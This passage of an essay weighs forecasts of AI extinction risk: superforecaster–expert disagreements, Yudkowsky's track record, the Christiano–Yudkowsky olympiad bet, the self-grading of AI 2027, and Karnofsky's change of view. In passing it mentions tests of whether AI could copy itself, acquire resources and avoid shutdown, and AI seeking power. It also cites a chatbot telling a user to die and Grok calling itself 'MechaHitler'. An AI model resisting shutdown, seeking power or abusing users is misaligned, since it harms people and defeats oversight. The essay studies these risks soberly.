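One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to shrink the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Measuring the gap in percentage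 points makes this tenfold increase look small.

The institute had hoped to find better questions, but it recognised that when two sides are so far apart, there is probably no single question whose answer both expect to bring them together. If there were one, they would already disagree less.

Other questions mattered mainly to one side. Progress in making AI safe would have changed the worried participants' estimates most, and a war between great powers would also have changed them a lot. The sceptics' estimates depended more on whether lethal new technologies appeared or AI systems sought power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much about extinction risk from AI's near-term economic effects, even though people often argue about them.

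Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because they trust those peers to notice important news. But if everyone waits for a peer to change their mind first, a group could ignore good evidence for a long time and then change its view all at once.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

The collaboration established that the sceptics were not simply people who thought AI would remain weak. The table compares the two groups' medians.

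| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

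"Severe harm" included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a large fall in human well-being. The two groups nearly agree on this question, which suggests that much of their dispute is about timing. Spread evenly over the thousand years, the sceptics' 30% would put about 2.3% before 2100, about nineteen times the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe. The gap is partly because severe harm covers much more, and perhaps also because the sceptics expect most of the danger to come after 2100.

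The institute found four main points of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The third and fifth steps of Ruth's argument directly cover the second and fourth points. The argument doesn't cover when any of this will happen or whether anyone will survive, so she and a sceptic could accept all five steps and still give different probabilities of extinction by 2100.

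These points rest on different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps. In the 2022 tournament, people who thought AI was more dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

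Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about whether the sceptics' nearly unchanged estimates count against the argument for danger. One thought they did, because careful people with little obvious reason to be biased had spent many hours on the argument and remained unconvinced. Another replied that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. That does make their final estimates weak evidence, since people who have already rejected an argument are likely to reject it again whether or not it is sound. But they could have raised their estimates a little after hearing the argument properly, and that they hardly did counts slightly against it. The worried participants' 20% is weak evidence for the same reason, since the organisers had chosen them for being worried.

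Alexander, who had lowered his own estimate after the tournament, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he wasn't going to keep lowering it each time superforecasters gave the same answer. This seems sensible, since the new sceptics were again mostly superforecasters and had been chosen for their low estimates.

Other scholars who have worked with their opponents report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many had run studies together, so they had new results to respond to. The people arguing about AI had only each other's arguments and a list of questions that would not be resolved until 2030.

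### Whether faster progress means more danger

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so they may have underestimated the danger as well. If capable AI arrives sooner than they expected, people will have less time to learn how to control it. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, seem to have reasoned this way. According to Astral Codex Ten, their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

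However, faster progress can explain only a small part of the gap between Ruth and the tournament's superforecasters. When the institute asked the superforecasters after the tournament to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose to 1%. So even if the results of 2025 had made them certain that AGI was coming, their estimate would still have been about 1% by their own account. Experts who answered the same question went from 2% to 6%. Most participants had already expected AGI before 2100, and they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after GPT-4 was released, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

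A high score on a mathematics test is also weak evidence of whether a system will have the goals its makers intended, or whether they could stop it if it didn't. Progress can even lower someone's estimate of the risk by alarming the public into acting. Three worried participants lowered theirs for this reason, citing the reaction to GPT-4.

The forecasters' error gives a better reason to trust their extreme estimates less. Someone who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance may have a mistaken view of AI, and their 0.38% may rest on the same view. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that a superforecaster's view is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 5% in that case. By the calculation that Ord and colleagues recommend for arguments that may be flawed, the superforecaster's 0.38% should rise to about 1.8%, which is nearly five times as high but still far below 60%.

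Whether the error should change Ruth's own estimate depends on what she expected. If in 2022 she had already assumed that AI would soon match gold medallists, her 60% includes that assumption, so she shouldn't count the result again. If the result surprised her too, she should probably raise her estimate for the first step of her argument, that developers will build systems that plan and act better than people do. She had already given that step 90%, so even raising it to 100% would move her overall estimate only from 59% to 66%.

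## The records of individual AI-risk thinkers

A few people were making predictions about AI long before most researchers worried about it, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions matter most to Ruth. He developed many of the arguments for alarm, and by 2022 he was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. If he is an unusually good judge of where AI is heading, her 60% may be too low.

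Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel takes the danger seriously, though he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He mostly doesn't address Yudkowsky's current arguments and instead examines other claims Yudkowsky has been sure of.

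### Forecasts that came due

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected the sudden arrival of nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet, and guessed it would come "no later than 2010". He thought people would certainly misuse it, so the only hope was to build a superintelligence first. Garfinkel believes this was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

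Yudkowsky was young, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still counts the nanotechnology forecast because it so closely resembles what Yudkowsky now believes about AI. Garfinkel also thinks the disavowal covers a different mistake. Yudkowsky regretted planning to build an AI without seeing how hard it would be to make it safe, but Garfinkel has not seen him discuss why his dates were wrong.

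It is hard to say how much these failures should count. Suppose Yudkowsky was 90% sure of both forecasts. Someone whose 90% claims come true nine times in ten would get both wrong only once in a hundred tries, compared with about once in six for someone whose 90% claims come true six times in ten. If the two forecasts were a fair sample, that would be a good reason to discount his confidence. But Garfinkel chose them because they failed, and calls his examples cherry-picked. A well-calibrated person who made twenty forecasts at 90% confidence would get about two wrong, and a critic could cite just those two.

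### The debate with Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team of programmers would have a few deep insights and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, which would then improve so fast that it soon surpassed everyone else. Hanson thought this underrated computing power and what he called content, meaning roughly data.

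Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were too weak to support such an extreme forecast. One was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, so the recipe for a mind must be short. Garfinkel replied that a short program might still need enormous computing power to learn anything. Another was that a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who do no science.

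The AI systems of the following years needed huge amounts of computing power and data, so Hanson's side of the debate has held up better on this point. But Hanson didn't foresee those systems either. He praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also makes Yudkowsky sound more extreme than he was. Garfinkel says Yudkowsky accepted that the economy might grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week, but a footnote quotes Yudkowsky's reply that this "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after AI had developed nanotechnology.

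Garfinkel also complains more generally that Yudkowsky has been surer than his arguments justified. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%. His case then relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which many people in the field have since come to doubt. He could have been right about the danger without having a good reason for the 50%. Ruth's five steps don't require a sudden leap, although one would make it harder for anyone to stop the systems in time.

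### Taking the ideas without the numbers

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. Ngo argued that people who open up a new subject will get some things wrong, and that most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a large claim. He thought we should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously and worry less about his exact probabilities. He also thought the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. That evidence is weaker if people moved because they admired Yudkowsky, which is the kind of deference that worried Garfinkel.

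Garfinkel answered that whether someone is original is a separate question from whether his probabilities are reliable. Most of Garfinkel's intended readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, showed how much can depend on the estimate of AI risk. Suppose a foundation can pay to prevent an engineered pandemic that would end humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing lasting good. If the risk from AI is below 50%, that chance is more than half. A foundation that used Yudkowsky's estimate could therefore undervalue its pandemic work by a factor of several thousand.

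Ngo proposed correcting the number before using it. In his example, the value of a research organisation depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and Ngo is 10% sure. One could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and Ngo's figure 70%, which yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. This lets an original thinker's view affect the estimate without dominating it. But the halving is a guess, because Ruth can't work out from two failures and a few disputed arguments whether to divide his figure by two or by fifty.

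Ngo also pointed out that a record of public statements can mislead, because some people state their own impressions and others state their all-things-considered credences, which also take other people's views into account. The first group will look more overconfident even if everyone is equally wise in private. If listeners then defer only to the second group, they will be deferring to people who had already deferred to others.

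Garfinkel later conceded that he had not really shown that Yudkowsky's bad predictions cancel out his long experience. He thought he should have either defended that claim or offered the list only as some evidence. He explained that while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed an impression that a dramatic and mistaken belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and had written down the examples that came to mind. He was ready to drop one example, about a mathematical argument that readers said he might have misunderstood.

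He did not change his view of the nanotechnology forecast. Some readers had compared it to a silly school essay, but few students found an organisation and spend years of their lives acting on an essay. He also did not accept that pioneers are especially reliable. Someone who becomes certain before the evidence is in will be early whenever he is right, so being early can be a sign of overconfidence. Ruth can therefore thank Yudkowsky for pointing out the danger without accepting his estimate of its size.

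### What one resolved disagreement can show

Yudkowsky has also made numerical forecasts that differed from those of someone whose judgement he respects, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, and in 2021 the two looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest began and work within the usual time limits. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at no more than 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%.

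The terms were less clear than this suggests, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", which would have given an AI several more months after the last contest. In a comment copied on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page about a prediction market, Christiano explained that he had first said 4%, then moved to 8% after looking at real problems and medal thresholds. He also wanted the stricter deadline to count.

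In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the IMO. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's account that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Some readers doubted at first that this met the terms, but the market eventually resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

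If Christiano's forecast was exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's exactly 16%, Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. Christiano had said beforehand that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, a bit being information theory's term for a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

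Suppose Ruth had thought the two men's outlooks were equally likely to be right. If their forecasts followed strictly from their outlooks, a likelihood ratio of 2 would make her 67% confident in Yudkowsky's. But Christiano had spent perhaps a few hours on the question, in a field where he had never worked, and Yudkowsky had spent less. Someone could share Christiano's whole view of AI and still have forecast 15%. Christiano first suggested that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but he withdrew this after a reader objected that a factor of 1.05 was more accurate. The table shows what each ratio implies if Ruth starts at 50%.

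| Likelihood ratio of each result | Confidence in Yudkowsky's outlook after one result | Results in a row needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 4 |
| 1.05 | 51% | 46 |

The figure of four in the first row is too low, because it assumes that every question turns out the way the olympiad did. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, such events happen only about one time in six, and each time one fails to happen, the evidence shifts slightly toward Christiano. On average, the evidence would then favor Yudkowsky by only about a twentieth of a bit per question. Ruth would need about 64 independent questions like this one before she could expect to be 90% confident in his outlook.

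Her estimate of the risk would change even less. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if Yudkowsky's outlook is right and 20% if Christiano's is. Her estimate starts at 55%. The olympiad result raises it to 67% if she uses the larger ratio, and to 56% if she uses the smaller.

Being on the winning side also required no special insight. One reader posted an estimate of 30%, which he said was just an intuition. By the same scoring, he beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Another reader thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. But Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

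The result was much better evidence about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap from 30% to 50%. Both changes correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 2, and anyone can make an update of that size from the event, regardless of who predicted it.

It isn't obvious where 64 good questions would come from. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but they found nothing clear-cut that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought fitted Christiano's outlook better than his, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year span before any catastrophe. But he could hardly win a bet against that until the catastrophe had begun.

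### A scenario graded by its authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors gave their critics far more to check. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the programming at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Few researchers expected anything so soon. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey did not expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people until more than a decade after 2027.

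Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first months with what had happened. They estimated that, on the things they could measure, real progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, so a real year covered roughly what the story put into eight months. The table gives some of the predictions.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
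| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

This is a respectable record for a story that many readers probably took for science fiction, but its authors graded their own predictions, and the score depends on their method. The average over individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the average over categories, which was lower, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was either slightly ahead of schedule or at 66% of the predicted pace. The lower figure uses the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

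A second grading, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), followed in the summer and puts reality at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. This figure is not directly comparable with the first grading's, because the authors had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which they had predicted badly. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. They may well have, but people are quicker to doubt a measure when it goes against them. Their story also had China's government merging its AI projects and racing to catch up in mid-2026, which they admitted had apparently not happened.

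Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline of AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that he himself expected things to take longer. Their mathematical model gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI that could replace the best programmers. Lifland's own estimate was 2030, to allow for whatever the model had left out, and he now thinks that date looks more accurate. Ord and colleagues recommend making this kind of allowance in case an argument is flawed, and here it seems to have helped.

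Later forecasts will be harder to score. The AI Futures Project now predicts when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically possible. If a government slows development, reaching a milestone late will no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

### A sceptic who changed his mind

Most people in Ruth's position are outsiders deciding whether to trust a group of contrarians. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed cluster thinking, faced that decision twice, reached opposite conclusions, and wrote down his reasons each time.

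He met supporters of the Singularity Institute in 2007 and never thought their subject was silly. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he didn't feel qualified to judge the Institute's arguments, and he was struck most by the fact that hardly anybody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He inferred that the experts must have strong objections, though he didn't know what they were.

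By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found one. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) compares AI to Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He called such a program a tool, and a program that carries out its own plans an agent. He argued that nearly all software consisted of tools, so people could build very capable AI as a tool and ask it for advice. The Institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and planned to make it safe by proving in advance that it had the right goals. Karnofsky thought this would fail more than 90% of the time, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Institute, read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered in writing.

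Four years later Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now considered AI risk a leading cause for philanthropy. A longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes what happened in between. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues often had no particular objection to the Institute's questions, but were mostly uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. Then in 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case more carefully. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or criticize it harshly. Instead, one prominent researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that there was a real problem. The criticisms that Karnofsky saw seemed weak, and none of the researchers he read used his own distinction between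 tools and agents. A conference early in 2015 convinced him.

This was a good test of Karnofsky's old theory, because the theory predicted objections that did not appear. Suppose he had been 80% sure that the experts had strong objections they hadn't voiced. If they did, there was perhaps a 15% chance that none would appear after a famous book provoked them. If they didn't, the chance was perhaps 80%. Silence should then have lowered his 80% to about 43%. He could have learned the same thing sooner by asking what reason AI researchers had to study the question, as Yudkowsky's adequacy analysis recommends. Karnofsky himself concluded that no academic field was responsible for the subject, so the lack of expert support was much weaker evidence than he had supposed.

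Another reason he gave was that learning more about deep learning and reinforcement learning had led him to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might never be able to see clearly how such systems reach their answers. Companies have since sold many AI agents, so he was probably right to drop the assumption that AI would remain a tool. He also cited improvements at the Institute and his growing fondness for the effective altruism community. This last reason should make Ruth more cautious, because his better opinion of the community may have come from knowing it better or from the sort of social influence that Sempere suspects in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the two would feel much the same to him.

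Karnofsky was partly right in 2012. He had early doubts partly because the Institute's staff thought they might build a superhuman AI themselves, well ahead of everybody else, which is one of the failures on Garfinkel's list. An outsider who correctly judges that a group overrates itself can still be wrong to ignore its worries.

### Who gets remembered, and for what

People retell Karnofsky's story because he changed his mind. Someone who looked into the Institute in 2012, found its case weak, and still thinks so has had little reason to publish an essay about it.

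Successes get retold for the same reason. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting what AI would be like in each of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists errors, such as when AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy and when the United States would restrict chip exports to China. The forecast was still impressive. But suppose a thousand people write posts like it, ten of them have real insight, and each of those ten has an even chance of looking prophetic. If each of the others has a 1% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about fifteen people will look prophetic, and only about five of them will have real insight. Kokotajlo's success should make Ruth far more interested in his next forecast, but it should not by itself convince her that the forecast is right.

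The forecasts that people forget can be just as bold as the ones they remember. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one person who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and another who offered to bet up to $100,000 that he would build a human-level AI by the end of it. Neither happened. It also includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The reviewer marks this "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. It would have been almost as hard to grade if it had come true.

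People who worry about AI sometimes underestimate how fast it will advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's forecasts from January of that year, and by March the forecast of how long a programming task AI could handle already looked too cautious. A reader's comment on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of an earlier, very influential forecast by Ajeya Cotra. According to the review, she was nearly right about spending and the price of computing power, but her overall estimate was wrong because she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%.

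A long list of correct predictions may count for no more than a short one if the predictions depend on a single assumption. If AI companies build data centres faster than expected, the predictions about computing power all come true together. By the formula for crowds of experts, fifteen predictions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count for less than two independent ones.

Nearly all the predictions that people have been able to grade are about what AI can do or how fast it is growing. Even on that subject, a good record can mean less than it seems to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about when AI will match humans, because some of them think the tests measure very little. Such records help Ruth mainly with the first of her five steps, and hardly at all with the third, which is whether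 developers can give a system exactly the goals they intend.

*AI 2027* made one prediction that came closer to the later steps. It said that by late 2025 systems in public use would no longer behave as alarmingly as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless users encouraged them to. In one of those earlier cases, a chatbot told a user to die. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample but could not decide how far it should count, because users had prompted some of the behaviour and the system had produced some of it unasked.
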